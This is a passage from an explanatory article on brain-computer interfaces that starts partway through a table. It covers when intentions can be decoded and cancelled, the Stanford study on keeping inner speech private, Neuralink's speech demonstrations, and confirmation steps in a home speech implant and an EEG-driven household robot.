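| +680 | Still has the cup only with the decoder that waits | Too late to help | Would have opened the hand if the user had gone ahead |

The early decoder is almost 1.2 seconds faster when the user goes ahead, but it removes the 300 milliseconds between −500 and −200 in which the user could still have cancelled. These figures come from different people and sensors, so a real pair of decoders would give somewhat different ones.

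Blankertz and colleagues conclude that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the user loses the opportunity to reconsider. A designer can't solve the problem by making the device act just after the point of no return. The researchers expect that point to vary between movements, and think it may be impossible to tell on a single occasion whether the user has passed it.

Early detection also requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. Schultze-Kraft explains that the duel needed early interruptions, so the researchers accepted more false alarms than most BCI studies do. For self-paced control, he recommends putting accuracy ahead of early detection, since a device must rarely act by mistake and the exact timing matters much less.

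Even a decoder that waited for the first muscle activity would have acted on some presses that the players then aborted. In about one in six rounds of the predicted stages, the players' muscles became active but they stopped before pressing the pedal. A dwell of a few hundred milliseconds, like those in the click devices, would give the user time to abort.

A device can still act on an early signal if the action is easy to reverse. Blankertz and colleagues mention tightening the seat belts when a driver seems about to brake. Similarly, a robot hand could start its motors while the user prepares to move but open only once the attempt is under way, so that the cup would stay where it was if the user cancelled.

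### Two ways to time an intention

Whether an early decoder acts before the user has decided depends on when the intention begins, and measurements of that time differ by about two seconds.

*Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) explains an alternative to Libet's clock that Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett introduced in 2008. Participants move whenever they like and hear beeps at random times. If they are intending to move when they hear a beep, they must cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignore the beep. The researchers then look at how long before each movement the ignored beeps occurred. Some occurred well before the movement, but closer to it there is a gap, because participants who heard a beep at that stage cancelled. The start of the gap marks the earliest moment they recognised an intention. Its end marks the point of no return, after which they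 heard the beep but moved anyway.

Matsuhashi and Hallett found that the intention began about 1.42 seconds before the movement and that the point of no return came 0.13 seconds before it. Their participants were not the people who had used Libet's clock, so Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, tried both the beep method and the clock on the same 12 people. In the beep task, participants pressed a button with either thumb to move to the next picture in a slide show. On average, the intention began 2.17 seconds before the press according to the beep method and 0.145 seconds before it according to the clock. The beep method gave the earlier time for every participant.

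The researchers suggest that the methods measure different stages of one process. With the clock, people have to notice an intention by themselves. A beep prompts them to check, so they may recognise an intention earlier than they otherwise would. On this account, an intention would develop over a second or two and have no single moment of beginning.

But the beeps may also create some of the intentions they are used to measure. Half of the 12 participants found it hard to judge whether they had been intending to move when they heard the beep, and three said that a beep sometimes gave them the feeling of intending. The later experiment tested these side effects on 16 people. Beeps made them act about 300 milliseconds sooner but did not change the brain's preparation for the movement.

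Using the clock to time intentions also has problems. Lavazza describes an experiment in which people heard a tone shortly after pressing a button. The later the tone came, the later they said they had formed the intention to press. People seem to work out when they formed an intention partly from what happens after they act.

Measurements of the point of no return agree much better, probably because they rely on whether people moved and not on their memory of a feeling. Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated it at 130 milliseconds and the Berlin group at about 200. The comparison of the two methods gave an average of 250 milliseconds, but individual estimates ranged from 80 to 670.

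When a decoder responds half a second before the movement, the user has been intending to move for well over a second according to the beep method, but isn't yet aware of the intention according to the clock method. In either case, most users could still cancel the movement, which is what matters for the device's design.

### Random build-up towards a threshold

Even the assumption that the early readiness potential reflects preparation is in dispute. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that much of it comes from random fluctuations in brain activity. In their account, a person moves when this activity happens to cross a threshold. A simple model of this kind updates the level of activity *x* at each small time step Δ*t*:

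*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + (*I* − *kx*ₜ)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which might come from the instruction to press the pedal at some point. The term *kx*ₜ is a leak that pulls the activity back down, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the random fluctuations. The steady push is too weak to raise the activity to the threshold by itself, so the timing of the movement depends on chance.

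Such a model can produce something like the readiness potential without any early decision. Researchers find the potential by lining up recordings by when each movement began and averaging the activity before it. The activity must have risen just before each movement to cross the threshold, so the average shows a gradual climb. Rises that faded before reaching the threshold are left out of the average, because no movement marks when they occurred.

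A decoder running all day would also encounter these faded rises. Suppose that in one hour 20 rises cross the threshold and lead to a movement, while 60 similar ones fade. Every movement follows a rise, so a classifier trained on movements would treat a rise as a strong sign of intention, even though only one rise in four leads to a movement. *Predict or classify* deals with this problem, in which aligning recordings to a known movement makes a signal look more predictive than it is. The paper's model also includes a separate veto step, so activity that crosses the threshold doesn't always lead to a movement.

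On this view, the brain commits to moving when the activity crosses the threshold, about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Schultze-Kraft points out that this is close to the point of no return, but that his data can't show whether the decision falls 1,000 or 200 milliseconds before the movement. In some of the unclear rounds in the duel, the player's brain activity may have drifted towards a movement and back without any decision. Those rounds would be neither cancelled decisions nor ordinary classifier errors. If a device acted on that drift, it would do something the user had never chosen.

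The debate continues because later experiments suggest that the potential is specific to voluntary action, though it could still have a large random component.

The timing of the potential also depends on planning. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, notes that in experiments like Libet's, the potential began about 1,050 milliseconds before the movement when people said they had planned ahead, but only about 550 milliseconds before when they reported no planning. In the duel, players had little reason to press at one moment rather than another, so random fluctuations could easily determine when they pressed. Someone who messages a doctor or calls a caregiver has a reason to do it then, and may have planned it. A decoder trained on spontaneous presses might not detect such commands equally well, and the duel didn't test this.

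### Button presses and paralysed users

The players in the duel were healthy, and most were in their twenties. They performed a single action with one foot, so the experiment tested whether and when they moved, but not how they chose between actions. Even in this simple task, the classifier was of little use for two of the 12 people recruited.

The Berlin group counted the 200 milliseconds back from the first activity in the calf muscle, but a severely paralysed user can't activate that muscle. Researchers could instead count from the moment the person attempts to move, but they would have to infer that moment from the same brain activity they wanted to test. The attempt may also unfold differently, because the person has no moving limb from which to judge its progress.

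Some findings suggest that parts of the result could also apply to paralysed people. Schultze-Kraft notes that other researchers have recorded readiness potentials before imagined movements. *Functional Equivalence of Imagined vs. Real Performance of an Inhibitory Task* reports similar EEG patterns, with a similar time course, whether people performed a stop-signal task or only imagined it. Lew and colleagues detected the intention to move a weakened arm with up to 92% accuracy in one of two stroke patients, but both could still reach for the targets. None of these studies measured how late a paralysed person can cancel an attempted movement.

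People in rehabilitation seem to notice a difference between wanting to move and starting to move. In *Robot-assisted voluntary initiation reduces control-related difficulties of initiating joint movement*, 19 people who trained with a powered exoskeleton answered questions about the experience. They described starting a movement as separate from both the earlier intention to take part and the urge to walk.

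## Private inner speech and the Stanford speech implant study

Inner speech consists of words said silently, with no attempt to move. A device can avoid responding to a cancelled movement by waiting a little longer, but waiting doesn't work for inner speech because it isn't the start of an action. Inner speech is also much harder for people to avoid in daily life. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) cites surveys in which most people reported often thinking in words they seem to hear, though a few report no inner speech at all.

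Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University and several other centres studied what a speech implant would do with such words. They published the results in *Cell* in August 2025, as *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They wanted to let paralysed people communicate by inner speech, but also to stop implants from revealing words that users meant to keep private.

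Most speech implants rely on attempted speech. In an interview published by Stanford Medicine (2025), the team explains that trying to speak can be slow and tiring for a paralysed person. If the paralysis is partial, the attempt can also produce distracting sounds and make breathing harder to control. Imagining the words would avoid these problems.

Four people took part, all of whom already had electrodes in the motor cortex as part of a clinical trial called BrainGate2:

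| Participant | Age and sex | Cause of paralysis | Remaining speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 68, woman | ALS | Could make sounds, but no intelligible sentences |
| T15 | 45, man | ALS | Severely slurred |
| T16 | 52, woman | Stroke in the brainstem | Slow and quiet, with little mouth movement |
| T17 | 33, man | ALS | None; on a ventilator and able to move only his eyes |

### A weaker copy of attempted speech

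The researchers began with seven short words, including "ban", "though" and "were". In separate blocks, the participants tried to say the words aloud, mouthed them, heard them, read them silently and said them in their minds. The inner speech was of three kinds: imagining the feeling of making the word, the sound of their own voice saying it, or the sound of another voice saying it. For each condition, a simple classifier used half a second of brain activity to predict which of the seven words it was. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

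In three participants, a classifier using signals from the lowest part of the speech motor cortex identified words better than chance in every condition, including silent reading. It identified 73% of the words when T12 imagined the feeling of speaking, compared with 98% when she tried to say them aloud. For T16, it identified 92% of the words she heard but only 80% of those she tried to say. A decoder using signals from her motor cortex would therefore receive plenty of information about other people's speech. Schippers and colleagues found the same problem in the patients who watched a woman pronounce syllables.

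These results did not explain how the brain produces inner speech without moving the mouth. The motor cortex might represent attempted and inner speech with unrelated patterns of activity, as some researchers have found for planned and executed arm movements. In that case, a decoder trained on attempted speech would hardly respond to inner speech. Alternatively, both might use the same patterns, but with activity too weak during inner speech to cause movement.

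To find out, Kunz and colleagues averaged the activity for each word in each condition and calculated how well the averages matched. On most electrode arrays, a word produced much the same pattern whether the participant attempted, imagined, heard or read it. Words with similar patterns in attempted speech also had similar patterns in inner speech. The main difference was in size. When T12 imagined the feeling of speaking, the distances between the patterns for different words were about 52% of those for attempted speech.

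Inner speech may vary too much in strength for a designer to use this difference by setting a threshold that only strong activity can cross. Cohen and Zhang asked eight people in a brain scanner to repeat syllables such as "ba" in their minds, sometimes softly and sometimes loudly. Areas involved in producing speech were more active during the loud syllables. A user silently shouting at the television might therefore cross a threshold that ordinary thoughts do not.

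But this evidence is weak. Cohen and Zhang found the difference only in an analysis whose results apply just to their eight volunteers. When they used a method that allows conclusions about other people, nothing was statistically significant. The scanner also measured blood oxygen across large areas of the brain, while an implant records electrical activity next to its electrodes. Nobody has yet compared soft and loud inner speech with the arrays that Kunz and colleagues used.

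### Decoding imagined sentences in real time

A sentence is harder to decode than a single word from a set of seven, because the decoder also has to find where each word begins and ends. Participants T12, T15 and T16 tested a real-time decoder on sentences shown on a screen. They repeated each sentence in their minds at their own pace, using whichever kind of inner speech they found easiest to keep up. T15 later settled on a mixture, in which he imagined moving his mouth and a well-known actor's voice coming out.

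The decoder combined a neural network with a language model, as the home implant's decoder did. The researchers trained it on up to an hour of inner speech and on older recordings of attempted speech. The older recordings were useful only because attempted speech and inner speech are so similar.

They scored the output by its word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the length of the original sentence. If a user thinks "I need good music" and the decoder produces "I need music now", one word is missing and one is extra, so the word error rate is 50%. A decoder that produces many extra words can have a rate above 100%.

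With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. T15 and T16 also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which covers nearly everything a person would want to say, and their error rates ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions. These sessions were short, with 15 to 29 sentences each. After decoding each sentence, the decoder continued to learn from the correct text, which a user at home would have to supply.

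All three participants nevertheless preferred inner speech, because it took less effort and looked more natural to other people. Attempted speech still gave fewer errors than inner speech for T15 and T16 on the same sentences.

The more important test for privacy used a separate set of decoders trained only on attempted speech. The researchers ran these decoders on recordings of the same people imagining sentences, and the decoders identified all three participants' inner speech better than chance. A device built only for attempted speech could therefore respond to inner speech too.

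Decoding can be better than chance here and still be very inaccurate. To calculate the chance level, the researchers paired each decoded sentence with the wrong original and measured the error rate again. A decoder that repeated every correct sentence five times would have an error rate of 400% but would still beat chance, because unrelated sentences of that length would score even worse. T12's decoder produced far more words than she had imagined, many of them duplicates. The test shows that some of the imagined content reached the output, but a listener might not have been able to follow it.

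### Thoughts that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the researchers told participants to produce inner speech. Private thoughts arise without instruction and might produce different brain activity. To study them, the researchers needed tasks in which people would probably talk to themselves unprompted, using words the researchers could guess.

One task tested short-term memory. T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them until a signal to move a joystick in those directions. The researchers expected her to repeat the directions silently while she waited. They trained a classifier on her neural activity from the two seconds before the signal to distinguish pairs of sequences that differed in only one arrow. It performed better than chance whether the differing arrow was first, second or third.

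She was about to move her hand, so the classifier might have detected her plan for the movement instead of silent words. Two further tasks tested this possibility. In one, she saw a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words. In the other, she saw three connected lines and had to draw them, which she could do by picturing the shape. Both tasks involved similar hand movements, but the classifier could not identify the directions in either.

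The researchers then told her to memorise the arrows either in words or as a picture. She remembered every sequence correctly both ways, but the classifier did better for all three positions when she used words. A classifier trained on her attempts to say the directions aloud also worked on the silent waiting period. Together, these results strongly suggest that the electrodes had picked up words she was using only to remember the arrows.

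The evidence from T16 was weaker. Her recordings contained information only about the first arrow, and only after the signal to move. Even when she used words deliberately, the classifier identified that arrow 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For the second task, T15 and T16 counted the shapes of one kind in a grid of 100 coloured shapes. There were between 10 and 20 of that kind, and nobody told them to count in words. The researchers then ran an inner-speech decoder on the recordings, with a language model that could output only the numbers from one to twenty. It treated each number separately, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards.

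The decoder was much better at detecting that someone was counting than at following the count. The decoded numbers rose during the count by an average of 0.48 from one to the next for T15 and 0.33 for T16, compared with 1 if every number had been decoded correctly. Recordings of ordinary imagined sentences showed no such rise. With the normal 125,000-word language model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per count for T15 and 2.0 for T16, even though each count went to at least ten.

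The third task came closest to ordinary thinking. T15 and T16 read prompts on a screen and thought about them for as long as they liked. Some prompts called for words, such as the lyrics of a song, and others for personal topics, such as a morning routine. A third kind told them to clear their minds. Afterwards, the researchers ran the inner-speech decoder on the recordings and counted the words it produced:

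| Prompt | T15: average words decoded | T16: average words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Think of something in words | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Think about a personal topic | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Clear your mind | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The decoder produced more words when the participants were probably thinking in words, and differences in trial length didn't explain this. For T16, though, the number of words didn't clearly differ between verbal and personal topics. She may have described her morning routine to herself in words, or the decoder may have responded to something else.

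The bottom row matters most for a device that is always on. When participants tried to think of nothing, the system still produced about five words at a time. Some of these may have been real inner speech, since few people can empty their minds on request. Others were probably noise that the language model had turned into words, as it does whenever the network outputs speech sounds. The researchers couldn't separate the two because they had no record of what participants were thinking.

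Kunz and colleagues state that they could not accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thinking. The decoder produced mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish this output, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants had thought.

Better electrodes might improve this, but perhaps only for some kinds of thought. Researchers disagree about how much thinking happens in language. The motor cortex may carry only more deliberate inner speech, such as rehearsing a phone number or recalling a lyric, and carry little information about half-formed ideas.

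Even gibberish is a false activation if the device speaks it during a silence, because the user gave no command. A listener may also mistake a plausible phrase for something the user meant.

### The motor-intent dimension

Attempted and inner speech would be hard to separate if they differed only in size, so the researchers looked for another difference. Their first recordings were unsuitable because each block contained only one kind of speech, and the firing rates that electrodes pick up drift over minutes and hours. A difference between a block of attempted speech and a later block of inner speech might therefore be due only to drift. A similar problem made the watch, imagine and attempt experiment hard to interpret.

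They therefore mixed attempted and imagined words at random within the same blocks, so that drift would affect both equally. All four participants now showed a clear gap between the two. The neural patterns for the seven words kept their arrangement, but attempting to speak, rather than only imagining it, shifted them all in one direction. The researchers call this direction the motor-intent dimension.

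To calculate it, they described each trial by a list of 128 numbers, two for each of the 64 electrodes on an array. They averaged these lists over all the attempted words to get *c*ₐ, and over all the imagined words to get *c*ᵢ. The motor-intent dimension is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

*v* = (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ) / ‖*c*ₐ − *c*ᵢ‖

The division gives *v* a length of 1, so it represents only a direction. For a new pattern of activity *x*, the dot product *x* · *v* measures how far the pattern lies along that direction.

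As an invented example, suppose each pattern has two numbers instead of 128, and the average is (4, 3) for inner speech and (7, 7) for attempted speech. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the inner-speech average scores 4.8 and the attempted-speech average scores 9.8. A new pattern of (6, 6) scores 8.4, so a decoder with a cut-off halfway between these averages' scores, at 7.3, would treat it as an attempt to speak.

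In the real data, the gap between attempting and imagining a word was about as large as the gap between two different words for T12, T16 and T17, and larger for T15. The researchers also tested what happened without it. They removed the dimension from each pattern by subtracting its share:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

They then trained a classifier to identify both the word and whether the participant had attempted or imagined it. Removing the dimension hardly affected how well the classifier identified the word, but made it significantly worse at distinguishing attempted from imagined speech in every participant. The dimension therefore mainly reflects whether the person is trying to speak. The classifier could still partly distinguish the two without it, perhaps because inner speech also produces a weaker signal.

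Three of the four participants moved their mouths or made sounds when they tried to speak, so the shift might have come partly from feeling or hearing themselves do it. T17 couldn't move his mouth, and an observer would have seen no difference between his attempted and inner speech, but his brain activity still showed the shift. This suggests that the signal survives in people with the most severe paralysis, although he is only one person and the researchers recorded him over just four days.

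A person can try to speak without wanting the device to speak, for example when muttering while reading or rehearsing a difficult conversation under their breath. The experiment didn't include such cases. Still, the dimension gives the user an easy rule to follow: words stay private unless the user tries to say them.

### Training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence

Kunz and colleagues used this rule to protect users of attempted-speech devices. These devices are usually trained on recordings of attempted sentences, labelled with their speech sounds. Inner speech resembles a faint version of those recordings, so a network that hasn't been trained to handle it turns it into words. The researchers added recordings of inner speech to the training data and labelled them all as silence. This is a version of the rest class used in brain-operated switches, filled with the activity most likely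 to cause unintended output.

The researchers tested both kinds of network on 30 sentences from each participant, repeating the training ten times to check that the results didn't depend on the networks' random starting values. They counted any output other than silence during an imagined sentence as a failure. Silence training greatly reduced these failures and left the accuracy for attempted speech largely unchanged. It also made the network's scores for the different speech sounds much less similar between an attempted sentence and its imagined version, which had been very similar with the usual training.

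The researchers ran this test only on recordings, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in live use, when a user sees or hears the output and may react to it, for example by trying harder when the decoder misses a word. The boundary between attempted and inner speech might also shift over months as the disease progresses.

It is also unclear what the network had learned to detect. The attempted and imagined sentences came from separate blocks, and the team's standard processing subtracts each block's average activity. This would remove part of any steady difference between the two kinds of speech, including part of the motor-intent dimension. The network may have relied more on inner speech producing a weaker signal, in which case it could still mistake unusually vivid thoughts for attempted speech.

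The inner speech in the training data was also deliberate, since participants repeated sentences from a 50-word vocabulary when prompted on a screen. The counting and thought-prompt recordings contained inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, so they would have been a more demanding test, but the researchers did not report running the silence-trained network on them.

### A silent password

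Silence training can't protect someone who uses inner speech to operate the device. Inner speech spares the user the effort of trying to speak, but the motor-intent dimension then no longer separates commands from private thoughts, because neither involves an attempt to move.

The researchers therefore gave the user a password, "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because it is long, has an unusual series of sounds and rarely comes up in conversation. The device decoded inner speech continuously but suppressed all output until it detected the password. The Utrecht implant's night mode worked on the same principle.

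Only T12 tested the password, in a single session. She saw 40 sentences made from the 50-word vocabulary, each shown once with an asterisk in front and once without. The asterisk meant that she should think the password before the sentence. Without it, she thought only the sentence. The device was correct if it produced output when she thought the password and stayed silent when she didn't.

The password system was right in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). The article doesn't specify whether the one error was a missed password or output produced when T12 hadn't used the password. A missed password would mean she had to think the word again, while a false unlocking would reveal something she had not meant to share.

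The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 93.23% to 99.97% for the accuracy, so the true failure rate could be anything from 0.03% to 6.77%. If a person thinks 1,000 silent sentences a day without wanting the device to respond, and the combined failure rate applies to those sentences, the device would unlock by mistake between 0.3 and 68 times a day. The figure of 1,000 is only a guess, and people vary a great deal.

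But only the 40 trials without the password can show how often the device unlocks by mistake, and the answer depends on which failure occurred:

| The single failure | False unlockings in 40 trials | 95% confidence interval for the rate | False unlockings per 1,000 silent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed password | 0 | 0% to 8.8% | 0 to 88 |
| False unlocking | 1 | 0.06% to 13.2% | about 1 to 132 |

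Both ranges include a device that would be pleasant to live with and one that would be intolerable. To show with reasonable confidence that false unlockings happen less than once a day at this pace, the researchers would need at least 3,000 silent sentences without an error. Collecting that many idle sentences would be easy. A person could wear the device for a few days with the output hidden while the software recorded each time it would have unlocked.

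The idle trials also differed from private thought. In each, T12 deliberately thought a sentence shown on the screen, and the training data contained many similar sentences without the password. Ordinary thoughts are less distinct, so they might be less likely to resemble the password. They are also much more varied than sentences built from 50 words, and they can include the password itself. Someone who remembers the film *Chitty Chitty Bang Bang*, or wonders whether the device is locked, may think the password without wanting to unlock the device.

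Another difference is the language model, which estimates how likely each sequence of words is, independently of the brain activity. The researchers built it from sentences that each appeared twice, once alone and once with the password attached. It therefore assigned the password a probability of about one half, and T12 used the password exactly half the time in the test.

The password would be much rarer at home than in the test, so the model would overestimate its probability, just as a click detector trained on equal amounts of rest and grasping overestimates the probability of a grasp. If only one sentence in 50 began with the password, a detection that was 95% likely to be correct in the test would be about 28% likely to be correct at home.

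Engineers could correct for this by lowering the probability the language model assigns to the password, but the 80 trials don't show how many more passwords the device would then miss.

When the device produced words after the password, its word error rate was 43%, even with the small vocabulary. The device could therefore detect that T12 wanted to speak much more reliably than it could decode what she wanted to say. Each sentence in the test was a separate trial, so the device didn't have to detect when she had finished and her thoughts were private again. A home system would need a rule for that, such as locking after a pause or a second password.

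### Neuralink's demonstrations

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, began its own speech trial in October 2025. The trial is an early feasibility study with six participants, according to the registration reproduced in Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*. In March 2026 the company released a video of one participant, Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, producing speech without moving his mouth.

ForkLog's *Neuralink patient plays World of Warcraft using mind control* quotes a Neuralink post describing an interface "designed to convert thoughts into speech". The software decodes speech sounds, combines them into words and plays them in Shock's original voice. According to Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient*, Shock trained the system by first speaking sentences aloud, then mouthing them silently and finally only imagining them. This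 order makes sense if imagined speech is a weaker copy of attempted speech, because the decoder can learn from the stronger signal first. Neuralink acknowledged that the prototype made errors and took a few seconds to respond.

The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that, in a video from September 2026, the user started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. The newspaper identifies him as Shock, but Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) names him as Terry, the trial's third participant. He had much more control than phrases such as "convert thoughts into speech" could suggest, because the implant didn't simply pick up whatever he thought. Since he switched the system on himself, the demonstration didn't test whether it could ignore his private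 inner speech.

Neuralink removed part of this protection a month later. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, describes a demonstration published on 29 October 2026 in which the software detected when the participant was trying to speak and when he was silent. Before that, he had to start and stop the decoding himself. The change makes conversation more natural, but the decoder now has to recognise the idle state.

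How hard that is depends on what the participant does when he "speaks". Antipov mostly describes brain signals from attempts to pronounce words, which the motor-intent dimension could help separate from private thought. The same report also describes him saying words mentally. Neuralink gave him a live display of his brain activity so he could try different ways of saying words in his mind and see which produced a stronger signal. If he learns to produce commands that stand out from his ordinary inner speech, the display might reduce false activations as well as word errors.

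According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), Neuralink also reported that one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%. That error rate is far lower than the 26% to 54% for inner speech in the Stanford study. However, Neuralink didn't say what task the participant performed, and if he was attempting to speak, the comparison is of little use for judging inner speech. Word error rate also covers only the sentences a person meant to say, so it doesn't measure how often the device speaks when the person doesn't intend it to.

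The October demonstration also used a silent password. The participant could give a task to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out actions on a computer, by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and then a request. The phrase has about ten speech sounds, compared with 14 in "chittychittybangbang", so it gives the decoder less evidence. A user is also more likely to think the name of the company that made the implant than to think "chittychittybangbang". A false detection could also have more serious results, because the agent might act on the thought that followed.

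## Asking the user to confirm: a speech implant at home and a household robot

A false detection does less harm if the device has a confirmation step, in which it shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a second signal before acting. Because this step comes after decoding, the user can see the result and catch a wrong word. A mental password comes before the message, so it can show that the user wants to speak but not whether the words were decoded correctly.

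The longest record of a confirmation step comes from the home speech implant described at the start. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, identifies its user as Casey Harrell, who appears as T15 in research papers, including the Stanford study of inner speech.

### From attempted speech to a voiced sentence

Harrell operates the implant by trying to speak. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, explain that the system detects when he starts and stops from brain activity alone. While he is silent, the screen shows his last sentence. When the system detects an attempt to speak, it displays words as it decodes them. An on-screen animation grows and shrinks while the system is detecting speech, so he can see when it has started by mistake. He can also turn speech detection off.

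Harrell can end a sentence by looking at a "Done" button for half a second to a second, which an eye tracker registers as a press, or by staying silent for six seconds. The software then processes the whole sentence again and picks the most likely wording. With the newest decoder, this typically takes 1.2 seconds for sentences under 20 words and 5.2 seconds for longer ones.

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes four buttons that the user then presses to rate the sentence as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. If he wants to fix it first, he can pick another version of the whole sentence, replace single words from a list of suggestions, or type on an on-screen keyboard. Only then does he choose whether to have the computer say the sentence in a copy of his old voice or type it into a program.

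If he presses each button in turn, a short sentence reaches the loudspeaker about three to four seconds after he finishes, plus the time he takes to read it. If he lets the six seconds run out instead, the delay is eight or nine seconds.

The check applies only to what the computer says or types. Anyone who can see the screen can read the words before Harrell approves them.

### Two years of checking

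By 2024 he had used the system in conversation for 248 hours. The later study by Card and colleagues covers more than 3,800 hours of use at home and 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated the sentences as follows:

| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences | Average per day of use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% | 220 |
| Correct after he fixed it | 12.9% | 53 |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% | 108 |
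| Incorrect (the remainder) | 7.7% | 32 |

In formal tests, the same implant decoded more than 99% of words correctly. These figures are compatible, partly because one wrong word makes a whole sentence incorrect. Harrell's sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word independently had about a 94% chance of being right, 53.3% of sentences would be entirely correct.

The formal result also comes from a slower way of speaking, in which Harrell read prompted sentences and tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he came to prefer mouthing the words without sound, which took less effort. In tests, mouthing raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but lowered the accuracy to 96.5%. The researchers write in the *Peer Review File* published with the study that he chose mouthing partly because he could correct the errors afterwards.

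In the first version of the correction screen, he spent an average of 19 seconds on each sentence, and 40% of the sentences ended up fully correct. In the latest version, he spent an average of 62 seconds, and the share rose to 59%. Peracha and colleagues take this as a sign that he found the extra effort worthwhile. In conversation, though, he often leaves a sentence at "mostly correct", since the listener can usually work out the rest.

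His ratings are the only measure of accuracy in daily life, because nobody else knows what he was trying to say. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1% of sentences, but the researchers couldn't check that estimate. Mistakenly rating a sentence "correct" also has a lasting effect, because the software retrains the decoder on the sentences he approves.

The eye tracker also provided the best evidence of false activations. The researchers classed a sentence as "tired or asleep" if the tracker had found no gaze for at least two minutes. They counted 3,714 of these and 139,364 sentences from when he was alert. Some of the "tired or asleep" sentences may be real, but others are the night-time nonsense described earlier. A system that spoke every sentence automatically would have said the nonsense aloud. Harrell's system requires him to look at a button first, which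 he can't do while asleep.

### How a language model produces sentences nobody meant

Nonsense is easier to notice than a fluent mistake, and the language models that make the implant accurate also make its mistakes fluent. A first language model assembles the decoded speech sounds into word sequences, and a larger one then rescores the 100 most likely candidates. Systems of this kind typically rank each candidate sentence *W* by a score such as

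score(*W*) = log *P*(*B* | *W*) + *λ* log *P*(*W*)

The first term measures how well the recorded brain activity *B* fits the sentence. The second, weighted by *λ*, measures how common the sentence is in ordinary language, regardless of *B*.

If Harrell tries to say "call Joan", the brain activity might fit "Joan" three times as well as "John". If "call John" is 20 times as likely as "call Joan" under the language model and *λ* is 1, the system will choose "John" and give it a probability of 20/23, or 87%. It would choose "Joan" if the signal were clearer and fitted "Joan" 100 times as well. The output therefore depends more on what people usually say when the signal is weak.

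Even pure noise can come out as words, as it probably did when participants in the Stanford study tried to clear their minds.

Card and colleagues published some of Harrell's sentences with his ratings. He marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect. A listener might question the sentence about killer whales. But Harrell also marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one word wrong, and nobody else could tell that it contained a mistake. Without language models, weak signals would produce strings of garbled sounds, so the listener would at least know something was wrong.

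Harrell's system also gives the language model his recent sentences as context. This should help when the conversation stays on one topic, but an uncorrected mistake could make a related mistake more likely in the next sentence.

Short messages benefit least from the language model. In written answers published by Card and colleagues, Harrell said the decoder works much better with more context and has trouble with sentences of three words or fewer. Many instructions a device might act on are that short, such as "stop" or "not yet".

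### A robot that checks every choice

Harrell's decoder is accurate enough that he can approve most sentences with little or no correction. *NOIR* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used confirmation with a much weaker signal. The Stanford system lets a person wearing an EEG cap direct a robot through household tasks, such as making a sandwich or wiping up a spill.

For each action, the user chooses an object, a skill and a position. To choose an object, the user watches it on a screen where each object flickers at its own rate, between 6 and 10 times a second. The visual part of the brain responds at the same rate as the watched object, and the software identifies this rate from ten seconds of EEG. To choose a skill, such as picking up or pushing, the user spends five seconds either resting or imagining moving the left hand, the right hand or the legs. To choose a position, the user moves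 a cursor along one axis at a time by imagining hand movements.

After each choice, the user confirms or rejects it through muscle tension, which the EEG cap picks up when someone clenches the jaw or frowns. The table gives the accuracy during tasks, along with the results of a later version:

| Choice | Chance level | NOIR | NOIR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 25% | 81.2% | 88% |
| Skill | 25% | 42.2% | 61% |
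| Position (left or right) | 50% | 73.9% | Changed to four directions |
| Muscle signal | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without confirmation, the first system would have been almost useless. If an action needed five decisions (one for the object, one for the skill and one for the cursor on each of three axes) and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 14% of the time, and most tasks needed at least four actions.

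The skill stage also has no idle state, because resting counts as one of the four answers. A user who stops paying attention still selects something, and only the confirmation step can stop the robot from acting on it.

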